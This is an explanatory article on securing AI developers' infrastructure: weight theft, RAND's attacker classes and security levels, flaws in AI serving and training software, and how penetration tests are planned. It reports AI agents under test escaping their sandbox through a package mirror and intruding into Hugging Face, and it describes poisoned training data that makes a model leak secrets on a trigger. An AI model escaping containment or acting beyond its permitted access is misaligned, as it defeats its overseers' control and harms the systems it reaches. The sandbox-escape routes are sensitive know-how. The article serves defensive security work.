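# Penetration testing, intrusion detection and zero-day exploits in the security of AI systems

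## What is being protected, from whom, and what the security terms mean

In a penetration test, people with permission try to break into a computer system, within an agreed scope, and report how they did it. Intrusion detection means recording activity on a system and raising an alarm when the records suggest a break-in. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not know about, so no fix exists when an attacker uses it. All three ideas are much older than modern AI and apply to banks and hospitals as much as to AI laboratories.

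AI developers are unusual in two ways. Their most valuable possession is a set of files that a thief can use immediately, without the people or machines that produced it. And since 2026, the intruder may be an AI agent, a model that runs programs and takes actions on its own. Sometimes it is an agent that the developer was testing.

### The parts of an AI developer's systems

A trained model consists of numbers, called model weights, that training adjusts until the model performs well. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American non-profit research organisation RAND, explains that weights are worth stealing because whoever copies them can run the model without paying to train it. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million and training Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, while running such a model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (a token is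 a word or a piece of one). At that rate, a thief could generate more than 15 trillion tokens from a stolen copy for what it cost to train GPT-4. The thief also needs the model's architecture, the plan for how the numbers fit together, but may be able to infer it from the weights. The developer cannot monitor, restrict or recall a stolen copy. RAND counted at least one irreversible leak of a leading model by 2024, and arguably two.

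The weights are trained in a cluster, a large group of specialised processors working on one job. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes how the company rents its research machines from Microsoft's Azure cloud and assigns work to them with Kubernetes, a widely used program. An intruder in the cluster could copy half-finished weights, alter the model by interfering with its training, or use the processors for free.

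The cluster also holds research secrets, such as training methods. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) estimates that these methods improved roughly threefold a year between 2012 and 2023, with the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance halving about every eight months. Stolen weights give a thief one working model, but a stolen training method improves every later model the thief builds, provided the thief has the processors, data and engineers to use it. Methods are also much harder to protect than weights, which run to terabytes, because a researcher can give away a method in conversation.

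Finished weights go into storage, which is rarely a single system. OpenAI advertises for engineers to run a storage platform that spans rented cloud stores and its own hardware and supplies both research and production. The weights then go to inference servers, the machines that answer users' questions. These servers must load the weights to work, and they must be reachable from the internet so that customers can use the product. They also handle customers' questions and the model's answers, so RAND's design for a highly secure inference data centre covers this inference data as well as the weights and algorithms. An intruder who could replace the weights on a server would control what every user of that server receives.

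Data pipelines gather, clean and deliver the text, images and code on which a model trains. Much of this material comes from public sources or commercial suppliers, so an intruder gains less by copying it than by changing it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that an attacker could plant training data that later causes the deployed model to collect and leak secrets when a trigger appears.

Before release, developers test their models in sandboxes, which are isolated environments for running untrusted code or a model under test. According to OpenAI's technical report on an incident of July 2026, each run in its sandboxes until then got its own container (a walled-off slice of a machine) with a command line and, depending on the task, a browser and a package installer. Separate controls governed what could cross the network boundary. For tests of hacking ability, OpenAI also switched off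 the filters that normally stop a model from pursuing dangerous cyber activity, so that it could measure the model's full capability. A sandbox can therefore contain an unreleased model with some of its safeguards removed, so it is worth guarding both against attackers getting in and against the model getting out.

Programs in a sandbox usually need other programs, but developers prefer not to let them download from the open internet. Instead, developers run an internal package mirror, a local service that supplies copies of public software packages. The sandbox must be able to reach the mirror, and the mirror must be able to reach the outside world to fetch new packages. This makes the mirror a possible route out of the sandbox, and agents under test at OpenAI got out that way in July 2026. An outside intruder who tampers with a package on the mirror can put their code on every machine that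 installs that package.

These parts are connected by a large number of machine identities, which are the tokens, keys and other credentials that software uses to prove to other software that it is allowed access. A person can confirm a login on a phone, but an automated job cannot, so its credential has to work unattended and will work just as well for someone who steals it. How much the thief gains depends on what the identity is allowed to do, and developers differ in how tightly they limit this. In 2024 OpenAI required several people to approve access to stored research weights, and made the permission expire unless somebody renewed it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still listed among the company's repairs removing potentially vulnerable shared services and reducing "standing privileges", which are rights that an identity holds all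 the time rather than only while a task needs them.

### A break-in, stage by stage

An engineer at a hypothetical AI company publishes example code, forgetting that it contains a token for the company's build server, the machine that assembles new versions of its software. A stranger finds the token and logs in. This is first access, and it took almost no skill. RAND's experts estimated that even an amateur would have a 40 to 60 per cent chance of making some progress with exposed credentials at an average technology company.

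The token allows the stranger only to start build jobs and read their results. But the server runs an old version of a common tool, which has a vulnerability, a flaw that lets someone do things they should not be able to do. The tool's maker released a patch eight months ago. The flaw has a CVE, a number in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, and a description that anybody can read. Security people call such a flaw an N-day, where N is the number of days since it became public. The stranger obtains an exploit, a working program or method that uses the flaw, and becomes the server's administrator. Gaining rights beyond those one was given is called privilege escalation.

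Old flaws like this one do real damage even at companies that should know to patch them. According to RAND, the breach of LastPass, which stores other people's passwords, began with a flaw in media software on an employee's own computer, more than two years after the patch came out. If the invented company's flaw had been a zero-day, diligent updating would not have helped, and the company would have had to rely on limiting what the build server could reach and on somebody noticing the intrusion.

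As administrator, the intruder can read the credentials that the server's jobs use. One of them belongs to the service that delivers finished models to the inference servers. The intruder uses it to move from the build server to the delivery service, and from there to the weight store. Moving from one compromised machine or account to others is called lateral movement. It requires no exploit here because each system accepts the valid credential.

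The intruder's next step is exfiltration, which means carrying the data out of the company. The size of the weights helps the defender, because terabytes leaving a network are easier to spot than an email. Egress control limits what data may leave, where it may go and how fast. The company's blue team, the people who monitor, contain and repair, might also have left a decoy key among the credentials on the build server. No legitimate program has any reason to use the key, so it exposes whoever tries it. A whole decoy system is called a honeypot. Dwell time runs from the intruder's first access until their removal. If the blue team sees the strange login on day 19 and shuts the last stolen account on day 26, the dwell time is 26 days.

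Breaking any one link in this chain would have been enough to protect the weights only if attackers had no other way to reach them. RAND points out that a company can secure everything else and still lose its weights through an extra copy that somebody left in a less guarded place. Progress against one category of attack does not make up for a gap in another.

### Scans, tests, exercises and bounties

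The same company could have looked for its weak points in several ways, and people outside the field often run these together.

A vulnerability scan automatically compares the company's machines with a list of known flaws and bad settings. It would have flagged the out-of-date tool on the build server but probably missed the token in the published code. It would certainly not have shown that the token, the tool and the delivery service's key together formed a route to the weights.

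A penetration test is meant to work that out. The company hires testers and agrees with them which systems they may touch, for example the build server and the systems it connects to. The testers try to break in, combining the weaknesses they find as an intruder would, and record how each step worked so that the company can fix those weaknesses. OpenAI reported in 2024 that an outside security consultancy had tested its research environment this way.

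A red team exercise starts with a goal, such as removing a harmless dummy file from the weight store. The authorised attackers may use any method a real adversary would try, including deceiving the help desk over the phone. Few people in the company know about the exercise, because it also tests whether the blue team, the company's defenders, can detect and stop the attack. If the attackers take the file and nobody reads the alarms they set off, the exercise has exposed a monitoring failure that a list of software flaws would not include.

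In a bug bounty, the company publishes rules and pays outsiders who report flaws under them. It hires nobody in advance, so many people can search for flaws and the cost depends on what they find. However, the company cannot direct them as precisely as it can direct hired testers, and it is unlikely to let them near the systems that store the model weights.

"Red teaming" has a second meaning in AI, which causes much confusion. Behavioural red teaming tries to make a model produce harmful or unwanted output, for example by talking a chatbot into explaining how to make a nerve agent. Getting the dummy file out of the weight store is security red teaming. A model could pass the behavioural test while its weights sat on an open server. The two activities overlap where a model's input can make the surrounding system run code. RAND counts prompts that trigger code execution among the ways to steal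 weights, but leaves out prompt injection (instructions smuggled into a model's input) where no code runs.

Other tests measure a model's own hacking ability. ExploitGym, one of the tests OpenAI uses, measures whether a model can find and exploit vulnerabilities. The model is the attacker in this test, so a high score doesn't indicate how secure the developer's own network is.

### RAND's attackers and security levels

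Much of the vocabulary AI developers and governments use to discuss this comes from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*. Companies had begun to publish policies promising stronger security for more dangerous models, but had not yet set out concrete plans for providing it. RAND wanted a common scale so that one company's promise would mean the same thing to another company or to a regulator.

It began with a catalogue of 38 attack vectors, ways of getting closer to a model's weights, in nine categories. Four of the categories cover ordinary computer intrusion:

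- running unauthorised code, by means of zero-days or of flaws with a patch;
- compromising credentials;
- undermining the system that controls access;
- bypassing that system, for instance through a misconfiguration or a forgotten copy.

A fifth category is specific to AI and includes distillation, in which the attacker trains an imitation on the model's answers without touching the file. The remaining categories are supply chain attacks, unauthorised physical access, unusual access to data or networks (such as wiretaps or the signals that leak from running hardware), and human intelligence (bribery, blackmail and planted job applicants). Most of the 38 vectors have documented real-world uses. RAND included others because experts judged them likely or vouched for secret cases. The catalogue covers only theft of weights, so it omits attacks that corrupt training data. Brass-Gershovich and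 colleagues later adapted it to research secrets and listed 44 vectors, six of them new, such as coaxing a researcher into saying too much.

RAND then sorted attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, by what they can bring to a single operation. Each class can do everything the classes below it can. Each of the five security levels is the security that would stop the class with the same number.

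| Attacker class | Who this includes | People and time | Budget up to | Level meant to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs, untargeted attacks | One person, several days | $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2 | Individual professionals, opportunistic attacks | One capable person, several weeks | $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Ten experienced people, several months | $1 million | SL3 |
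| OC4 | Leading state-backed groups, standard operations | 100 people, a year | $10 million | SL4 |
| OC5 | The most capable states, top-priority operations | 1,000 people, years | $1 billion | SL5 |

A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its class of attacker, or most of that class's operations. SL5 is defined more weakly, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most of its class's operations, and RAND added that nobody could achieve SL5 at the time. RAND put insiders and crime syndicates together in OC3 because defending against either costs about as much, even though the defences only partly overlap. A disgruntled researcher has far less money and skill than a syndicate, but starts with access that the syndicate would have to work to get.

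To match defences to attackers, RAND scored each attack vector from 1 to 5 for each class of attacker. A score of 1 means a chance of success of up to 20 per cent, and a score of 5 means more than 80 per cent, in a single operation against an average technology company with only basic security. Finding and using an individual zero-day scored 1 for amateurs, 2 for lone professionals, 4 for OC3, and 5 for both classes of state operation. The defence against a vector generally belongs to the lowest security level whose attackers score above 1, so by that rule protection against individual zero-days starts at SL2.

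A low score can mislead because it describes a single attempt. If ten attackers try independently and each has a 10 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. Real attempts are not independent, since a defence that stops one will often stop the next for the same reason. The true figure would therefore tend to be lower, but it would still be well above 10 per cent.

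All of these scores are expert judgements. RAND interviewed 32 people from government, the security industry and AI companies, showed them draft scores and revised the drafts. Most of the experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and RAND describes the results as a "center of mass" of opinion, not as averages. The experts agreed fairly well about amateurs and criminals but much less about states. They disagreed almost completely about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND also gave reasons to suspect that its scores were too low, mainly that the most capable attackers' operations seldom become public. I would therefore use the scores to rank threats, but not for much more than that.

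The scores also date from before AI agents could find and exploit flaws by themselves. RAND marked seven of its vectors, including social engineering and all the AI-specific ones, as liable to change very fast, but did not mark zero-days. In July 2026 OpenAI attributed an intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to its own models under test, and expected such incidents to become more common. RAND classifies attackers by their people, time and money, but an agent changes how much skill a given sum will buy. If a rented model can do an experienced professional's work, someone with an amateur's budget may be able to attempt what RAND thought only OC2 or OC3 could manage. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues nevertheless kept the five definitions unchanged in 2026. The definitions fit an agent that starts inside a developer's sandbox even less well. Like an insider,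 it has access from the beginning, but RAND assumed that insiders would have much less expertise than a professional hacking group, which may not be true of an agent.

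## Weak points in the software that AI developers run

An intruder, whether a person or an agent that started in a sandbox, usually has to find a flaw in a particular program to get further. AI developers run many open-source programs that are only a few years old, and a flaw in one affects everyone who runs it.

### Model files that run code when opened

Python programmers have long saved data with pickle, a format built into the language that can store almost any object a program uses. For years PyTorch, a leading library for training models, used it to save model weights. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the object, and those instructions can call functions, so opening the file can run whatever code its author put there. This was a minor risk when researchers opened only their own files, but it is a serious one now that people download models from strangers.

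The intruder gains the rights of the program that opened the file. *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in LLaMA-Factory, a popular program for adapting existing models. Its web page let a user enter the location of an adapter, a small file of extra weights that adjusts a model. The program fetched the adapter, even from a remote site, and opened it with PyTorch's loading function without checking that the contents were safe. A user of the web page could therefore run code on the training machine.

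Some models and datasets also come with a Python script, because a new model design needs new code or the data needs unusual unpacking. The library that loads them can download and run the script, often only after the user turns on a setting that allows it. Whoever controls the model's page controls the script, including later versions. A flaw in a dataset loader played a part in the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face.

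Templates cause a similar problem. A template is text with gaps for a program to fill in, and it is used to put a conversation into the format a chat model needs. Template languages allow small calculations inside the gaps, so a program that accepts a stranger's template without restricting those calculations may run the stranger's code.

Hugging Face developed the safetensors format so that a weights file contains no instructions to run. A short header lists the name, number type, shape and position of each block of numbers, and the rest of the file is the numbers. The format doesn't protect against malicious scripts or templates that come with the weights, and it can't show whether somebody has tampered with the numbers. For older files, PyTorch's loading function has by default accepted only plain data and a short list of approved types since version 2.6, released in 2025. A cautious developer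 will still convert these files to safetensors on an isolated machine that holds no credentials.

NVIDIA's Megatron Bridge, which converts models between Hugging Face's format and NVIDIA's own, also needs protecting. Four teams attacked it in May 2026 at Pwn2Own, a contest in which researchers demonstrate new exploits for prize money. According to Trend Micro's *GenAI Is Both Hunter and Hunted at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026), the teams said they had found many exploits, though they needed only one to win.

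### Servers built for a trusted network

Ollama lets people run language models on their own computers, and Ray divides a large computing job among many machines. Neither requires a login by default, because their developers assumed that only trusted people could reach them. *InferD* (Hammouchi and Lenzini, 2026) describes this as a recurring pattern in AI software, in which the developer assumes a trusted network and leaves the operator to provide one. Ray's documentation calls for a firewall around the whole cluster. Ollama initially accepts connections only from the machine it runs on, but its documented setup for several users opens it to every network that machine is on.

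Many operators never add the missing protection. For *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (2025), Hou, Han and colleagues used a search engine for internet-connected machines to look for 15 programs that serve models or support work on them. They identified each program by signs such as its page title and usual network port. On 20 April 2025 they counted 320,102 reachable services, of which 129,811 sent traffic unencrypted.

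A reachable service may still require credentials, so the researchers then sent requests without them to a sample of the services for most of the programs.

| Program | Use | Services found | Sampled | Answered without a login |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama | Running models locally | 155,423 | 384 | 309 (80%) |
| Jupyter Notebook | Writing and running Python in a browser | 24,531 | 379 | 53 (14%) |
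| vLLM | Serving models to many users | 6,077 | 362 | 10 (3%) |
| Open WebUI | Chatting with a model in a browser | 37,242 | 381 | 2 (0.5%) |
| Ray Serve | Serving models from a Ray cluster | 365 | 188 | 1 (0.5%) |

If the Ollama sample was random, about 125,000 (±6,000) Ollama servers would have responded to requests from strangers. Three-quarters of the sampled servers responded to a request to list their models, and 57 per cent responded to a request to generate text. About 28 per cent responded to a call to the function that deletes models, although this does not prove that they would have deleted one.

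The total of 320,102 services needs more careful interpretation because it includes about 29,000 copies of Jupyter and FastAPI, which people use for much besides AI. In addition, 6,206 of the services shared one domain name and two internet addresses, so the number of careless operators must be much smaller than the number of services. The reassuring figure for Ray Serve is also misleading, since it covers the part of Ray that delivers models to users, while attackers targeted the part that controls the cluster.

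They did so in at least two waves, which the security company Oligo named ShadowRay. De Yeager, in *ShadowRay 2.0*, dates the first from September 2023 to March 2024. In November 2025, Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025) reported in *ShadowRay 2.0* that attackers were again using the same flaw, CVE-2023-48022, to take over clusters and make each one help spread the attack. The attackers used the stolen processors to mine cryptocurrency. Ray's missing login was an N-day with no patch, because Ray's developers regarded it as a design decision and disputed that it was a flaw.

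Mining cryptocurrency is a fairly mild use of such access. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Securing the AI Agent*, point out that an intruder on an open inference server can also copy or corrupt its models, and that some workflow programs would let the intruder run any code on the machine. An open server also makes other flaws worse. In 2024 researchers disclosed a flaw in Ollama, nicknamed Probllama, that let a request reach files outside its permitted folder. Hammouchi and Lenzini note that the configuration recommended in Ollama's own documentation let strangers exploit the flaw over the internet with full administrator rights.

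A login and a firewall would have stopped most of this, but operators first have to know what software they are running. Yang and colleagues explain why an ordinary vulnerability scan may not show them. Many AI programs are too new to be in the scanners' catalogues. Others number their versions in ways that scanners can't compare. For example, llama.cpp, a program for running models on modest hardware, uses build numbers such as b7824. Scanners also look mainly for classic web flaws, so they may overlook a service that works as designed but doesn't require a password.

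### Containers that share a GPU

Training and inference use GPUs, processors that do many calculations at once. To run several jobs on one machine, called the host, operators put each job in a container. Containers are lighter than virtual machines because they share the host's operating system. A program in a container can't normally use the host's GPU, so NVIDIA supplies the Container Toolkit, a set of libraries that gives containers access to it. The toolkit has to make changes on the host while setting up a container that may belong to someone the host's owner doesn't trust.

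Nir Ohfeld and Shir Tamari of the security company Wiz exploited that position at Pwn2Own in May 2025 and won $30,000. In *Pwn2Own Berlin 2025*, the organisers' account of the final day, Childs (2025) classifies the flaw as "External Initialization of Trusted Variables", which means that an outsider can set a value that a program then trusts as its own. The NVIDIA flaw received the identifier CVE-2025-23266, and Trend Micro classifies it as privilege escalation.

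Two more entries succeeded against the toolkit a year later. One exploited a use-after-free, a bug in which a program keeps using memory after releasing it, so an attacker may be able to fill that memory with something else.

An intruder who escapes from a container to its host may reach the models, data and credentials in the host's other containers. Trend Micro notes that the attacker must already have some access to a container. That is a real obstacle at many companies, but a customer who rents GPU time starts inside a container, and so does an agent being tested in a sandbox like OpenAI's.

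Operators can update the toolkit and keep parties who don't trust each other on separate machines. They can also give each party a virtual machine with its own operating system, which is a stronger but imperfect barrier. At Pwn2Own in 2026, one researcher broke out of a virtual machine on VMware's ESXi and altered another on the same host. He won $200,000, four times the top prize paid that year for breaking the Container Toolkit. The organisers set the prizes, so the ratio is only a rough guide to how much harder the attack was.

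### Packages and the mirrors that supply them

A programmer who installs one package usually gets dozens of others it depends on, written by people the programmer has never heard of. If an attacker takes over one author's account, the next update can carry the attacker's code to everyone who installs it. Yang and colleagues single out gateway libraries, which pass a company's requests to various model providers. A malicious gateway library can read or change every request.

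Packages can also contain accidental flaws. Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems*, studied 854 machine-learning repositories (collections of a project's code) and found that flaws clustered in certain components that the projects depended on. Some of these were AI software, such as Google's TensorFlow, but those with the most severe flaws also included the Linux kernel, the encryption library OpenSSL and the image library Pillow. Some affected projects had no effective way to pass on patches.

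An internal package mirror helps with both problems, because the developer can decide which versions to offer and far fewer machines need internet access. But it also concentrates the risk in one service that almost every machine trusts. The flaws that let OpenAI's agents out of their sandbox in July 2026 were in Artifactory, a widely used mirror product. A badly configured mirror can also deliver a stranger's public package to a machine that requested an internal package with the same name.

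Developers can record a cryptographic hash, a kind of fingerprint, for each package they approve, and refuse any file that doesn't match. This catches files swapped after approval but not packages that were already malicious, so some developers also wait before accepting new releases. A separate machine can fetch packages from the internet and pass only approved ones to the mirror, which then needs no outside connection. Since untrusted programs can send requests to the mirror, it needs patching as urgently as a public-facing server.

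### Credentials that open too much

The build server in the earlier example gave access to the model weights because it held a credential for the delivery service. Software tends to accumulate such permissions because engineers notice only when a new job has too few, usually within minutes, when it fails. Excess permissions don't cause a failure, so they can go unnoticed until somebody steals the credential.

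LiteLLM, a popular gateway program, holds the keys a company uses to reach OpenAI, Anthropic and other providers. It takes requests from the company's other programs, attaches the key and forwards them to the provider. Hammouchi and Lenzini describe a flaw from 2024 that let an attacker choose where LiteLLM sent a request, with the key still attached. This is server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to make a request with the server's own network access and permissions. Their decoy servers later caught a program that was built to collect cloud credentials and sent through a different LiteLLM feature.

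Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor are similarly vulnerable because they work through a programmer's own tools, often with the programmer's access to code and keys. Contestants found flaws in all three. Trend Micro attributed these flaws partly to developer tools with more power than an agent should have, and to agents that ask users to accept risks the users may be unable to judge.

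A developer can give each job its own identity, limit it to the data that job needs, and make it expire when the job ends. This won't keep an intruder out, but it reduces what they can steal. The developer can also use a gateway that attaches keys only to requests going to approved addresses.

### The same flaw in different projects

A flaw found in one program may also exist in similar programs. To measure how common this is, Dong and colleagues collected 688 public repositories of AI infrastructure and 251 vulnerabilities that researchers had disclosed since January 2024. Most of the projects were new, with 262 dating from 2025 and 148 from the first three months of 2026.

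Independent projects often did the same jobs and tended to have the same faults. Of seven popular frameworks for training models, six had code for resuming from a saved model and six could connect to vLLM. The researchers found nine cases of unsafe model file loading, in five projects, and 11 flaws, in seven projects, that let an attacker choose which address a server contacts. Another 13 flaws, in four projects, let users get around access controls. All 251 vulnerabilities came from 18 projects, however, so the figures don't measure how common such flaws are in the hundreds of other projects, where fewer people may have looked for them.

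The researchers call a recurrence of this kind a variant. The same type of attacker-controlled input reaches the same type of dangerous operation, with the same check missing, but through different code. They found a variant of the LLaMA-Factory flaw in ms-swift, another program for adapting models. LLaMA-Factory passes the adapter's location from one function to the next until it reaches PyTorch's loader, while ms-swift writes the location into a command and starts a separate program, which opens the file. A tool that follows only function calls would stop tracing the input where the separate program starts.

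Their own tool, INFRASCOPE, uses language models to search for variants, beginning with one known flaw. It first writes a description of that flaw: what sets it off, which check is missing and which parts of the program are involved. It then ranks other repositories by similarity, taking the plain average of five scores:

s = (description + application + users + J(modules) + J(dependencies)) / 5

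The first three terms measure how alike two projects' written profiles are. J is the number of items the projects share divided by the number that appear in either, so two projects with eight modules each, six of them in common, score 6/10. The tool keeps repositories that score at least 0.5, and adds the next most similar ones if too few qualify.

In the chosen repositories, an AI agent first inspects modules that do the same work as the flawed one, then modules that call those or are called by them, and then the rest. It keeps notes on the files it has read and the ideas it has rejected, because models lose track of them in long sessions. A second agent then checks each suspected flaw against the code and, if it can do so safely, tries a test attack in an isolated container.

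The researchers gave INFRASCOPE eight known flaws and 20 repositories to search. It reported 31 candidates, of which the researchers judged 24 real, a precision of 77 per cent. Claude Code, given the same eight flaws, found 25 real ones but raised 39 false alarms and used more than seven times as many tokens. INFRASCOPE's false alarms came mainly from programs meant to run code, such as a notebook that executes what its owner types.

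INFRASCOPE also missed many flaws. It found 24 of the 69 real flaws that the three tools in the comparison found between them, a recall of 35 per cent. Its true recall is probably lower, since the 69 excludes flaws that all three tools missed. Much of the shortfall came from a limit of three rounds of inspection per repository. When the researchers raised the limit for a speech program called GPT-SoVITS, INFRASCOPE found the missing flaws after the eighth round, at about three times the cost.

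Dong and colleagues count over 20 zero-days, including three flaws in OpenClaw, a popular agent program. At the time of writing, 11 of their findings had been acknowledged and four had CVE numbers. The others depend on the researchers' own judgement, although disclosure was probably still under way for some.

Variants are harder to fix than a flaw in a shared package, where one patch fixes every project that installs the update. Each variant needs its own patch and has no CVE for a scanner to match until somebody reports it. Publishing the first flaw also gives attackers a good idea of what to look for in similar programs.

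### Whether AI software is unusually weak

The hacking contest Pwn2Own offers a rare chance to see AI programs attacked alongside older ones. Its organiser, Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative, added an AI category in 2025. Trend Micro's *Pwn2Own Berlin* lists six targets in the category and says contestants had to run code of their own choosing, so getting a chatbot to misbehave would not count. Contestants made 12 attempts, on four of the six targets. Zero Day Initiative's *Pwn2Own Berlin 2025* (2025) records the first win, $20,000 for an exploit of Chroma, a database for AI applications. Wiz then broke Redis, a general-purpose database, and another team needed four separate flaws to break Triton, NVIDIA's inference server. A third team broke Triton with a flaw that NVIDIA already knew about but had not yet patched. SecurityWeek's *Hackers Earn Over $1 Million at Pwn2Own Berlin 2025* (2025)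 reports that $140,000 of the $1,078,750 paid out was for attacks on AI targets.

In 2026, attacks on AI targets earned about $496,000 of the $1,298,250 awarded. The larger share is weak evidence about how secure the software is, because the organisers had widened the category to 13 targets and now included coding agents. Success rates are better evidence. The daily results in *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (Childs, 2026) show that 23 of 26 attacks on AI targets succeeded, or 88 per cent. Nine of those successes relied at least partly on a flaw that somebody had already reported. Attacks on everything else, such as Windows, browsers and Microsoft's servers, succeeded 13 times out of 18, or 72 per cent. With so few attempts, the gap could easily be chance, and contestants enter only when they think they have a working exploit.

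A successful attack on an AI target earned about $22,000 on average, compared with roughly $60,000 for other targets. This difference is consistent with AI programs being easier to break, but the organisers also pay more for products whose failure would do more damage.

Trend Micro calls the AI flaws "not edge cases but architectural", arguing that AI products were hacked because they accepted anything an outside tool or service sent without checking it. But its report also describes hacks of older products in the same contest. One researcher took complete control of a Microsoft Exchange email server, and another broke into SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing server, without logging in.

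The flaws are mostly of familiar kinds. Foundjem and colleagues found that the most common in machine-learning repositories were denial of service (making a program unavailable), poor checking of input and buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of a block of memory. Yang and colleagues call the risks "often mundane in mechanism but severe in consequence". Much of this is because the software is new. In *Breaking AI Inference Systems*, Ventuzelo (2025) says his team attacked Ollama and Triton at the 2025 contest partly because the code was new and changing fast, and because the software loads untrusted model files. The team had found seven flaws in Ollama in the months before the contest.

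AI programs differ widely from one another. In the survey by Hou and colleagues, 80 per cent of the sampled Ollama servers answered requests from strangers, but only 3 per cent of the vLLM servers did. Trend Micro considered Chroma generally well hardened, although one team broke it. A fair test of whether AI programs are especially weak would compare them with older software when it was the same age and size, and none of these studies does that. The evidence fits ordinary flaws in young software better than a special weakness of AI, except in programs whose makers chose not to require a login. Those programs won't necessarily become safer with age. Attackers were still taking over Ray clusters in November 2025, two years after the first wave began.

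## How a penetration test of AI infrastructure is carried out

Researchers found most of the flaws above by studying one program at a time, but an intruder needs a whole route from a first foothold to the model weights. Penetration testers look for such routes. The *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, issued in 2008 by the US government's standards agency, NIST, sets out the basic order of work in four phases: planning, discovery, attack and reporting.

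The European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) is a more demanding guide to red team exercises, in which testers imitate attackers who might really target the company. It is meant for banks and other financial companies, though any industry can use it. Testers at an AI developer can draw on both documents.

### Permission and limits

Testers do things that would normally be crimes, so they need written permission first. The document that grants it, which NIST calls the rules of engagement, lists which systems they may attack and which they must leave alone, the methods and hours allowed, and whom to call if something breaks.

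NIST gives a payroll database as an example of a system to leave alone. At an AI developer, the equivalent would be a large training run. Thousands of processors work in step, so a crash on a few machines can stop the whole run and lose the work done since the last saved copy. If 10,000 processors cost $2 an hour each, losing three hours costs $60,000. The developer can give the testers a small replica of the cluster instead, but the replica won't have all the forgotten accounts and exceptions that build up on the real one. The ECB accepts more risk and has testers attack live systems, after the company has checked that it can restore them. One compromise is to let testers look around the live cluster but use exploits only on the replica.

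An AI developer may not be able to authorize a penetration test on its own. NIST advises getting written consent from the owner of any network the developer doesn't control. This matters to a company like OpenAI, which rents its research machines from a cloud provider.

Under the ECB's framework, only a small control team inside the company knows about the test, and it can stop the test at any time. Its members must be senior enough to hear about any alarm before the blue team calls the police. Testers log the time, target and command of every action so that the company can tell their work from a real intrusion. If they find a real intruder, NIST recommends that they report it at once and stop testing the affected systems.

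### Starting inside, with a decoy as the goal

Testers who start from outside might spend weeks sending deceptive emails before a researcher falls for one. In an assumed-breach test, the company skips this stage by giving the testers a researcher's laptop and account. The test measures how far an intruder could get from there, but not how hard it would be to take over the account.

NIST describes much the same arrangement as an insider scenario, in which testers receive the access and information an employee would have. The ECB calls such help a "leg-up" and justifies it on the grounds that real attackers can spend months preparing. The company may not use a leg-up to achieve the testers' goal for them or to switch off a security control.

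A sandbox is another sensible starting point. Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* describes how agents broke into OpenAI's research infrastructure by combining several weaknesses, including unknown flaws and credentials leaked online. A human tester can start with what an agent under test would have, typically a command line in a container and access to the package mirror, and look for a way out. The developer should keep models out of that sandbox during the test, because they could use any hole the tester opens. (AI agents can also do the testing, which raises problems of its own.)

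The ECB requires at least one "flag", a goal for the testers to reach, for each system in the test. Real model weights would be a poor flag, since success would put another copy of them at risk. The developer can instead make a decoy file of random numbers with the format and size of a real model's weights. The decoy must have the same permissions as the real weights, or the test won't show how well those are protected. It also needs to be full size to test limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, such as the one Anthropic uses. A one-page text file would be too small to trigger such a limit.

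The ECB asks for at least three attack scenarios, which must cover confidentiality, integrity and availability. For an AI developer, these could be copying the decoy weights, changing a marked file in a training dataset and shutting down a spare inference server.

### Reconnaissance and attack

The testers first find out which machines the researcher's account can reach, what programs those machines run, and which files and documents the account can open. They check the programs against databases of known vulnerabilities and their own experience. NIST notes that people working by hand are much slower than scanners but can find obscure flaws that scanners miss.

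This manual work matters more for AI software, because the catalogues cover it poorly. Yang and colleagues built a scanner, AI-Infra-Guard, to fill some of the gap. It covers more than 75 AI components with over 1,400 rules, and it distinguishes vulnerabilities it has verified from those it infers, for instance from a version number.

A tester confirms a suspected vulnerability by exploiting it. This often gives only a little more access, so the tester goes back to reconnaissance, looks at what is now within reach, and tries again. Testers can agree to stop before any step that would do damage. If they gain administrator rights on a critical system, they should tell the company immediately rather than waiting for the final report.

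The ECB sets aside at least 12 weeks for the attack, with weekly progress meetings. If the testers get stuck, the control team can give them more help so that they spend the remaining time on the next obstacle.

### An invented test

Suppose a developer puts a one-terabyte decoy file among its finished models and gives two testers a researcher's laptop. The main weight store releases a file only when two people approve, and the testers never get past that requirement.

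The testers notice that any employee can read the logs of jobs on the cluster. One failed job printed its credential into its log. The credential belongs to the evaluation service, which measures how well finished models perform. The finding is modest because the service has no access to the main weight store.

The service only needs to start jobs in its own project, but its credential works in every project on the cluster. This excess permission would also look minor in a report. The testers use it to start a job in the release team's project, where they find a shared disk holding temporary copies of finished models, including the decoy. Every job in the project can read the disk, which the release team probably thought was acceptable because only its members were supposed to start jobs there.

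Together, the exposed credential, the excess permission and the unguarded copies give anyone who steals a researcher's account a path to the weights.

The testers then send the decoy to a server they control. The developer limits outgoing data from this part of its network to 10 megabytes a second, so the whole file would take about 28 hours to send.

| Day | What the testers did | What the systems recorded | When the blue team noticed |
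|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Logged in from an unfamiliar address | The login, with an alarm | After 40 minutes, but an analyst assumed the researcher was travelling |
| 3 | Opened 1,900 job logs from other teams | Each log opened | Never |
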